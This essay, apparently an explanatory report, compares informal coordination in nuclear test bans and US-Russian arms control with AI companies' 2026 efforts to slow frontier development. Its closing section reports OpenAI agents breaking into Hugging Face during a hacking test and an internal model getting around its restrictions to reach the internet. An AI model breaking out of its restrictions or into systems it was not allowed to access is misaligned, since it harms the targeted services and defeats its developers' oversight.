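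Even so, testing fell sharply after the treaty. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, counted more than 2,000 test explosions in the fifty years before it and fewer than a dozen announced in the thirty years after. Robert Floyd heads the treaty's organisation in Vienna, so he has an interest in crediting the treaty. But the moratoria began before the treaty, and by then American scientists had learned to maintain warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The treaty's main effect was probably to turn a pause by a few governments into a general expectation that no country would test.

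### A network without a treaty in force

The organisation has built the treaty's monitoring network without waiting for the missing ratifications. Floyd reported that it had certified 307 of 337 planned stations and laboratories by February 2026. Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, hydrophones record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It detected all six tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017.

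One advantage of the network over national technical means is that its data go to all member states, so a government in Africa or South America does not have to rely on American or Russian accounts of what happened. Sharing the data also makes alarms public, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that public mistakes are less damaging than private ones.

The treaty also allows inspections at short notice, but only once it is in force. Until then, the organisation can only practise them. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that in November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, searched part of Namibia for planted evidence of a simulated nuclear test.

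The present arrangement therefore combines explicit and implicit coordination. Rivals negotiated the norm and an international body runs the sensors, but the nuclear powers refrain from testing largely by choice and because they expect the others to do the same. The sensors would almost certainly detect a full-scale test but might miss a very small one, although the treaty bans both. A ban on all nuclear explosions is much simpler than a ban on those above 500 tons, but far harder to verify because it includes the smallest explosions.

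### The dispute over very small tests

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, saying it was matching the United States, which had never ratified. Russia remained a signatory and promised not to test unless the United States did. In September 2026 its foreign ministry repeated that it was observing the moratorium on testing, according to the state broadcaster RT (2026).

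On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Fortune (2025) reported that three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would conduct the tests, said they would be "noncritical explosions" involving the other parts of a weapon. Such experiments do not break the treaty.

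The accusations behind the order became more specific in February 2026. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told diplomats in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, had hidden it by decoupling, and was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the charge groundless and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

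JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) records that Floyd first said the network had detected nothing on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February he added that it had detected two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, both far below 500 tons, and that their cause could not be determined from the data. The Norwegian research foundation NORSAR also found a small signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's old test site. The signal had strong compression waves and weak shear waves, a pattern explosions tend to produce because they push outward in every direction. Some earthquakes have the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

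Decoupling makes the problem worse. The best result on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 70. The American National Academies of Sciences estimated in 2012 that the factor would be 20 to 40 in hard rock like that at Lop Nur. An explosion of 400 tons would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Instruments near a familiar site can detect signals that small, but proving that a bomb caused the tremor is much harder. Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the US government had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise such tests.

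The importance of a hidden test depends on what the state conducting it could learn. The National Academies judged that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple, low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve its designs. Neither would give China a sudden, decisive advantage. The United States has data from 1,030 tests and China from 45, so China would probably learn more from a general return to testing. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would get this chance to catch up.

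A policy of testing "on an equal basis" is a form of tit-for-tat, which depends on knowing what the other side has done. The United States made its accusation more than five years after the event, on evidence that other governments could not check. If it responded with small secret tests, China and Russia would have the same difficulty interpreting them. A large test would be visible to everybody and would probably prompt a response in kind. RT reported that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said in November 2026 that Russia would take measures if the United States or anyone else resumed testing.

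As of late 2026, no government had announced a nuclear test explosion since North Korea's in September 2017. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) found that the Trump administration was probably still considering explosive testing but had taken no active steps towards it that year. The association, which campaigns for the treaty, had earlier estimated that the United States would need at least 36 months to prepare a contained underground test. New drilling and construction at China's Lop Nur test site have revived the worry of 1961 that a rival is preparing to test under cover of a moratorium. Satellite images show the construction this time, but they don't reveal what it is for.

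Governments could reduce the uncertainty without bringing the treaty into force. In 2023 the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, Jill Hruby, proposed that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their permitted experiments. The United States, Britain and France proposed talks on similar measures in May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials had also held quiet talks about the alleged test. CNN reported in October that China had suggested mutual visits to weapons laboratories, which Chinese officials denied. On 8 October an American official gave a presentation at the United Nations that several diplomatic observers described as "confrontational". When it announced the event, the American mission had called the norm against testing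 "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". After the presentation, the Arms Control Association judged the prospects for the talks proposed in May to be murky.

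## American and Russian nuclear arsenals

Instruments on other continents can detect a nuclear test, but a warhead fits in the back of a lorry and emits almost nothing that a distant sensor could pick up. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore first limited things that were easier to watch, such as missile silos. When they went on to limit mobile missiles and warheads, they had to negotiate definitions and let inspectors in. Even so, they made their deepest cuts in short-range weapons by public announcement. Since February 2026, no treaty has limited the size of American or Russian nuclear forces.

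### Bomb material

In April 1964, Johnson and Khrushchev announced cuts in the production of bomb material. The United States gave up very little, because it already had more than it needed. Johnson had announced part of the American cut in January, before Khrushchev promised anything. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons later that year, while the Soviet Union continued until the late 1980s. Khrushchev had not said how much he would cut uranium production, and he lost power that October. The United States had no good way of telling whether his successors kept the promise.

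Both arsenals kept growing despite the announcements. The American stockpile rose until 1967, when it passed 31,000 warheads, and the Soviet stockpile rose until the mid-1980s. A government can easily offer to make less of something it has too much of, and its rival can easily match the offer, but such offers don't require either side to give up any weapons.

### Silos, submarine tubes and multiple warheads

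In 1961 the American scientist Jerome Wiesner wrote that many Western experts thought the Soviet Union could secretly build a decisive missile force. Some were so afraid of deception that he could not imagine a level of inspection that would reassure them. In *Politics over Promise*, a study of how domestic politics obstructs arms control, Miller (1984) quotes the passage to show how hard verification looked at the time. Reconnaissance satellites made the problem manageable within a few years, because missile silos take many months to dig and cannot be moved.

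The SALT I agreement of May 1972 limited missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. It froze land-based launchers for long-range missiles at the number each side had built or started, 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It also capped missile tubes on submarines at 710 and 950 respectively. Each side promised not to hide its launchers from the other's satellites. The United States could accept lower limits because it had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile, each with its own target.

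A silo looks the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or three. By 1975 the United States had put three-warhead missiles in 550 of its silos, adding 1,100 warheads without building any new launchers. It also refitted 31 submarines, each with sixteen tubes, for missiles that carried about ten warheads apiece, or nearly 5,000 in all. SALT I therefore held, but the competition it was meant to restrain continued through increases in the number of warheads per missile.

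The two governments could have stopped the buildup of missiles with several warheads earlier by banning flight tests. Such missiles need many tests, which radar can follow, so a ban would have been fairly easy to check. In 1970 the United States proposed banning tests and deployment, but it had already done much of its own testing and also asked for inspections that it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The Soviet Union, which was behind, proposed banning production and deployment while allowing tests.

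Participants later disagreed about who was to blame for the failure to ban missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, blamed the Soviet Union. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, concluded that "we had not been willing seriously to negotiate for a MIRV ban". Miller argues that Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a ban partly because the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly opposed it. The American lead did not last, because the Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple warheads in the mid-1970s and its larger missiles could carry more of them.

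### Observing an unratified treaty

The second round of talks covered missiles with multiple warheads. In November 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met at Vladivostok and agreed that each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, including up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. These limits then became hard to change. When President Carter proposed deeper cuts in 1977, Soviet officials privately told his administration that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to get the Vladivostok accord, according to an account that Miller cites.

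SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, kept the limit of 1,320 but also counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles towards it. Nobody could see from outside how many warheads a missile carried, so the treaty counted missiles by type. Once a side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having several, even if it carried only one. Each side could observe the other's tests by radar and by intercepting telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground in flight.

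The Senate never approved the SALT II treaty. It already faced strong opposition when Carter asked for a delay in January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both governments still used the text as a guide to what they expected of each other, and they tacitly enforced the limits they had spent seven years negotiating. When a new American missile submarine went to sea in 1985, Reagan had the navy dismantle an older one to stay within the limit on missiles with multiple warheads.

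The arrangement limited growth better than it reduced forces. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 missiles and bombers when it signed the treaty, which would have required it to come down to 2,250 by the end of 1981, but it never made that reduction. A government that stops adding weapons can easily resume if its rival cheats, but one that destroys 250 launchers under an unratified treaty may not get them back.

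In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations. One dispute was over the SS-25, a new truck-mounted missile. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based missile, and the Soviet Union had already chosen another. It said that the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13. The treaty allowed modernisation if the two versions were nearly the same in size and load, but American officials disputed Soviet claims about how much the SS-13 could carry. The Soviet Union was also encrypting much of its telemetry, which made compliance with the counting rules harder to check.

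The United States exceeded the limit of 1,320 that November, when it fitted cruise missiles to another B-52 bomber. The Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being, and neither side began a sudden build-up. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, and by late 1986 the two governments were negotiating much deeper cuts.

### Inspectors at bases and factories

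The INF Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 of them and the Soviet Union 1,846. Inspectors compared each side's declared stocks with what they found, watched the missiles being destroyed and returned at short notice to check that the bases were still empty. For thirteen years American monitors also watched the gates of a factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals. The factory had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, and their first stages were so alike that satellite images could not have shown which missile was leaving.

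Inspectors under the INF Treaty could visit only the sites each side had declared. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had supplied them but hadn't mentioned them in the treaty talks. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that images of debris have since confirmed that Russia fired the missile at Ukraine.

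START, signed in 1991, applied inspection to long-range forces. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. As in SALT II, each type of missile counted as carrying a set number of warheads, but inspectors could now examine the missiles themselves. They chose a missile, the hosts took off its nose cone and draped the warheads in covers that hid their design, and the inspectors counted the shapes underneath. They checked only that the missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it.

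Mobile missiles were harder to count than silos, because two satellite photographs of a missile truck may show the same truck twice, and another truck may be hidden in a forest. START required every mobile missile to have a unique identifying number and normally confined the trucks to declared areas. Monitors counted new missiles as they left the factory. Up to seven times a year, each side could also ask the other to open the sliding roofs of its missile garages so that satellites could see in.

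### The initiatives of 1991 and 1992

START took nine years to negotiate and left out short-range weapons such as nuclear artillery shells. Less than three weeks after the signing, hard-line Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet republics began to break away, and several of them had short-range nuclear weapons on their territory. Estimates of the Soviet stockpile of these weapons ranged from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000. President Bush wanted them moved to secure storage while Moscow still had a government that could move them.

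In a televised address on 27 September 1991, Bush announced a long list of cuts to the American nuclear arsenal and asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev replied on 5 October. Their announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads on land | Destroy all | Destroy all, and nuclear mines too |
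| Short-range weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Remove all, destroying many and storing the rest | Remove all, destroying some and storing the rest |
| Warheads for air-defence missiles | Not included | Move to central storage and destroy some |
| Long-range bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert |
| Long-range missiles on land | Take off alert the 450 oldest that START would remove | Take 503 off alert |
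| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missile projects and a short-range missile for bombers | Cancel a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |

Gorbachev also promised to cut long-range warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 that START allowed. A second exchange followed after the Soviet Union had dissolved. On 28 January 1992 Bush ended production of several long-range weapons and limited the B-2 bomber programme to twenty aircraft. The next day Yeltsin confirmed Gorbachev's promises and added figures to some of them. Russia would destroy a third of its short-range naval warheads, half of its air-defence warheads and half of its short-range warheads for aircraft.

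A treaty could not have brought about the withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons in time. Negotiators would have had to define a short-range weapon, exchange figures that both militaries kept secret, and find a way to count thousands of small warheads in depots. The US Navy had long resisted letting foreign inspectors aboard its ships. Both legislatures would then have had to approve the text, and the Soviet Union dissolved three months after Bush's speech. Under the informal arrangement, the last short-range warheads had left Ukraine for Russia by May 1992.

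Bush did not make the main American withdrawals depend on a Soviet response. This approach was closer to Osgood's GRIT than to conditional reciprocity, and Gorbachev responded eight days later. He probably needed little persuading, since he had as much reason as Bush to fear losing control of the warheads. Both armies also had less and less use for these weapons, which were meant for a war in the middle of Germany.

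The United States set out to destroy its entire stock of nuclear weapons for ground forces, about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia now has about 1,794 short-range warheads, at least 85 per cent fewer than the Soviet Union had in 1991. Age and a shortage of money must account for part of that decline, but no treaty has removed as many warheads from service as quickly as these cuts did.

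The lack of verification mattered more as relations worsened. Neither side had told the other how many short-range weapons it had at the start, so neither could check how many were left. In the 2000s American officials complained that Russia had kept warheads for its ground forces that it had promised to destroy, but they could not say how many. In 2025 the American government still estimated that Russia had 1,000 to 2,000 short-range warheads. Most of the missiles and aircraft that could deliver these warheads can also carry conventional ones, so counting launchers does not show how many nuclear warheads Russia has.

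The uncertainty hindered later agreements. In February 2026 DiNanno, the American under secretary of state, called Russia's advantage in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States and cited it as a reason not to keep the old limits on long-range forces. The United States is also weakening its side of the bargain by developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines. Bush had removed such weapons by announcement, which left later presidents free to bring them back. It is still hard to argue that he should have waited for inspectors, because waiting in 1991 would probably have left thousands of loose warheads in several new countries.

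### What New START counted

START II, signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never came into force. A short 2002 treaty lowered the limit on warheads but had no inspections of its own. When START expired in December 2009 before its successor was ready, the American and Russian presidents said they would keep working in its spirit. New START took effect in February 2011. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, counts it as the eighth strategic arms agreement between the two countries since 1972.

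New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A further limit of 800 included empty launchers, to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of silos that it could quickly fill. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the two sides counted the warheads actually on each missile, whereas START had attributed a number to each missile type. Bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. The treaty instead arbitrarily counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry sixteen to twenty.

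Each side could make eighteen inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors chose one missile at short notice and checked whether it carried the number of warheads the host had declared. Up to eight more could be at places that held only undeployed equipment. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, so that the United States could observe it by satellite.

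Checking ten missiles a year would probably have exposed large-scale cheating. If Russia had secretly added two warheads to one in ten of its roughly 520 long-range missiles, it would have gained about 100 warheads, or 7 per cent of the limit. Ten random checks would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one altered missile within a year. If Russia had cheated on only one missile in a hundred, the chance of detection would have fallen to about 10 per cent, but Russia would have gained only about ten warheads.

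The system broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that it could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He also complained that Ukrainian drones had attacked Russian bomber bases with Western help. Revealing a base's layout is more dangerous during a war, when someone may use the information immediately. By the time of the suspension, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

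Russia stopped supplying data but said it would keep to the limits, and the United States stopped supplying data in response. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The last American figure, for March 2023, was 1,419. The State Department later reported that it was confident Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but could not rule out that it had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the department reached this conclusion using satellites and other national technical means. Without inspectors, these methods could reveal a large violation but not a small one.

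### After 5 February 2026

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, provided that the United States "acts in a similar spirit". He did not offer to resume inspections or data exchanges. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* notes that the offer came during talks on ending the war in Ukraine. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea. But *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

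The two countries had no binding cap on their long-range offensive weapons from 1977, when SALT I's limits on missiles ran out, until START took effect in December 1994, because SALT II never came into force. Many commentators were therefore not quite right to describe the end of New START as the first time since 1972 that the countries had no such limit. Lewis and Stein, two arms control specialists, credit this correction to Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). The earlier gap is only mildly reassuring, because both sides added thousands of warheads during it.

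Reports soon conflicted over whether the two governments had reached an informal understanding:

- On 5 February the news site Axios, citing people familiar with talks in Abu Dhabi, reported that negotiators had discussed observing the limits for at least six more months.
- Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the next day that the two sides had discussed arms control and that both would act responsibly. But he told reporters that "it's hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Associated Press (2026).
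- On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. He added that Russia had reason to believe the United States was in no hurry to abandon them.
- On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, rejected the idea of a "gentlemen's agreement". "I know of no such agreement", he said in remarks reported in RFE/RL's *New START*, and he added that the United States was no longer bound by the limits.

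These accounts can mostly be reconciled. Negotiators may well have discussed a six-month understanding that neither president approved. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reported later that month that it was still unclear whether the two sides had agreed not to add warheads, and quoted Yeaw as saying the matter was "still in the President's hands". Lavrov's promise depended only on what the United States did, not on a deal. This is weaker than the parallel declarations of 1964 or 1991 because only Russia has promised anything, and any American restraint is undeclared.

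The treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads can still serve as a focal point for both sides without the treaty, but its definitions have not survived as well. Lewis and Stein argue that without agreed terms, each government can decide for itself what counts as a deployed weapon. Their example is the Oreshnik, a missile Russia has based in Belarus, which Lewis says Putin treats as long-range or medium-range as it suits him.

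Neither government seems to have tried to repair this. In August, six months after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had declined to discuss the limits under present conditions. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) that Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization issued a declaration on 11 November regretting that nobody had taken up the Russian offer.

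### Whether either side has exceeded the old limits

No government now publishes the relevant figures, so outsiders estimate them from satellite images, official statements and old treaty data. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces gives one estimate on its page *Current status*, and Kristensen and colleagues give another. The table adds one warhead for each bomber, as New START did. The bomber figures are approximate.

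| | United States, February 2026 (Kristensen and colleagues) | Russia, January 2026 (*Current status*) | Russia, March 2026 (Kristensen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on land-based missiles | 400 | 930 | 892 |
| Warheads on submarines | 970 | 544 | 704 |
| Bombers, at one warhead each | 65 | 57 | 57 |
| Total, against a limit of 1,550 | about 1,435 | about 1,530 | about 1,650 |

The United States was more than 100 warheads below the old limit in February. Russia was either just below it or about 100 above it, depending on how many warheads its submarine missiles carry. Estimates of that number differ, and inspectors no longer check it. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia "appears to remain below the limits", although their figures for its missiles alone come to 1,596. Missiles on submarines under repair might explain part of the difference, since the treaty did not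 count empty tubes as deployed.

No public evidence shows that either side has gone far above 1,550 deployed warheads, and both were below the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers in the latest figures. Russia may be slightly over the warhead limit, as it may have been while the treaty was in force. The American estimate dates from the month the treaty expired, so it would not show any warheads added since. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reported that the air force was prepared to put more warheads on its land-based missiles if ordered, but that all 400 still carried one each. Lewis thinks the navy may load more warheads onto its submarines as they return to port, and that neither the public nor the Russians would be able to tell.

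Both countries could add several hundred warheads without building new missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could put about 400 more on its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 more on its submarines. The United States could add up to 400 on land and, realistically, 400 to 500 at sea. Loading bombers would take days or weeks, submarines many months and land-based missiles several years. Gottemoeller warned the Senate in February 2026 that Russia could pull ahead if the two sides began an arms race.

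Such a breakout would probably not give either side a decisive advantage. The side that fell behind would still have hundreds of warheads on submarines that its rival could not find, and it would have months to add more. Cheating therefore gains little, which helps explain why a limit that neither side can check precisely has not collapsed. The greater danger is probably that planners who cannot see the other side's warheads will assume the worst and add more of their own as a precaution. According to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, the Stockholm institute SIPRI expects both countries' deployments to rise in the coming years.

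A co-author of *The Aftermath* has suggested a return to limits on weapons that satellites can count. States would use satellites to count each other's silos, mobile launchers, submarine tubes and bombers, and would cooperate to make the counting easier. The agreement would not need inspectors, which is an advantage while Russia is at war. But it would bring back SALT I's weakness, because either side could add warheads to its launchers without changing the count.

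### China as a third party

American officials cite China as a main reason for not keeping the New START limits. Yeaw divides the problem into six blocks, the long-range and shorter-range nuclear weapons of the United States, Russia and China. New START covered two of these, American and Russian long-range weapons. SIPRI estimated that China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. According to *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026), American officials also argue that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty anyway, and that the United States could soon face two nuclear equals instead of one.

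Two nuclear powers can agree on parity, but a third can make it impossible to satisfy everyone. Suppose the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia insists on as many as the United States. If China has 1,000 and Russia has 1,550, the United States wants 2,550. Russia then wants 2,550 too, so the United States wants 3,550, and the process never ends. Both demands can be met only if China has no warheads.

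Tacit restraint has the same difficulty. If the United States adds 300 warheads because of China, Russia will still face 300 more warheads that could reach Moscow. Lavrov's promise depends on American numbers, whatever the motive for increasing them, so a response aimed at China could end Russian restraint. Gottemoeller reaches the opposite conclusion to Yeaw. She told the Senate that the United States would be worse off dealing with China's build-up and "a rapid Russian upload campaign" at the same time. On this view, Chinese growth makes a limit on Russia more valuable, even one that leaves China out.

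China refuses to join talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, and says that the United States and Russia must cut first. Simple limits would be hard to apply to China. An equal ceiling of 1,550 would let it more than double its forces, while a freeze or a fixed ratio would make its inferiority permanent, as the naval treaties did for Japan. China also benefits from restraint between the other two without having to accept limits itself. In February 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, urged the United States to respond positively to Russia's offer.

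When Russia suspended New START, it said that future talks would have to take account of Britain and France, which are American allies. If Russia insists on including them and the United States insists on including China, Russia's partner, the negotiations would involve five countries instead of two. Trump has been less insistent on including China than his officials, and told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without it.

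The United States could also decide that it does not need to match both rivals. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that may put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. Destroying those forces takes more American warheads whenever a rival adds launchers, while retaliation only requires that enough American weapons survive an attack. Elbridge Colby, who is leading the review with the head of Strategic Command, said in August that with China armed too, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". If the United States adopted this change, Chinese growth would no longer require it to exceed the old limits. However, the review also favours more short-range nuclear options, and supporters of a larger force in Congress object to it.

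On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. It repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, Reuters, 2026) reported that the declaration contained no commitments to reduce nuclear arsenals, and that Putin acknowledged afterwards that it was not ambitious and that nobody would have to comply with it.

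The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear talks, either with the United States alone or among the three countries. But Kommersant reported that he thought three-way summits might bring a detailed discussion closer. The year that Putin offered in September 2025 ends in February 2027, when Russia is due to reconsider whether to keep to the limits.

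## AI companies and the attempt to slow down in 2026

In 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies said that the industry should slow down, and two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, held back some of their own work. They did so even though companies building advanced AI have never had a treaty and most of what they would need to monitor happens on computers inside their own facilities. By contrast, American and Russian planners can still count each other's missile silos now that their treaty has lapsed.

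Much of the concern was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought this process had begun across the industry by the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

### A condition nobody could yet meet

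In June Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement. At the end, it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if there were ways to check on other companies and if other developers at or near the frontier (the most capable models of the day) verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). OpenAI answered that governments should decide.

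The offer was a conditional declaration, like Churchill's naval holiday, but it committed Anthropic to less. Churchill had named the year and the number of ships. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause would have to specify what started it, what ended it and who would judge, but its offer specified none of these. No rival could have met the condition that summer, because the means of verification did not exist.

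In July, senior employees of several leading companies signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The employees could not commit their employers to anything, but the statement showed each company's leaders that people inside rival companies also wanted to slow down. The leaders could not easily have learned this from their rivals' products.

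### OpenAI pauses on its own

OpenAI was the first of the two to announce a pause, partly because of its own failures. In July, a large group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI gave a second reason in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day. Early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety rules class as critical.

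TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the August pause lasted two weeks. It applied to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. The company continued to sell new models, however, and had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A rival could therefore have wondered whether OpenAI had paused training out of caution or because it was short of computers.

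OpenAI paused again in late September, after an internal model got around its restrictions and reached the internet. TechSpot reports that this pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI promised to resume only after checking its fixes and testing them against deliberate attacks. On 28 September it held back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

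Both pauses were unilateral, since OpenAI tied them to its own safeguards and asked for nothing in return. Its rivals kept releasing models. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google continued to update its Gemini models. OpenAI did not hold back for long either, and by 17 November the research group Epoch AI was comparing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Fable 5.2.

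### The September essay and its replies

Shortly before 11 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but that it could be hard to get them to agree. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team from an outside body, such as the AI testing organisation METR, much the same access as employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
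- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first of three steps regardless of what its rivals did. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that evaluators had started work. The other two steps were proposals.

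Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public on the day the essay appeared, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Kanchwala's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported that Altman endorsed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and added that pacing did not mean stopping. In the parallel declarations of 1964, each leader promised a particular cut. The 2026 replies were weaker because they supported an idea without giving a date or a quantity.

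The companies had also been talking privately. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed within days of the essay that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Such talks could lead to explicit coordination, but the companies published no terms limiting their pace.

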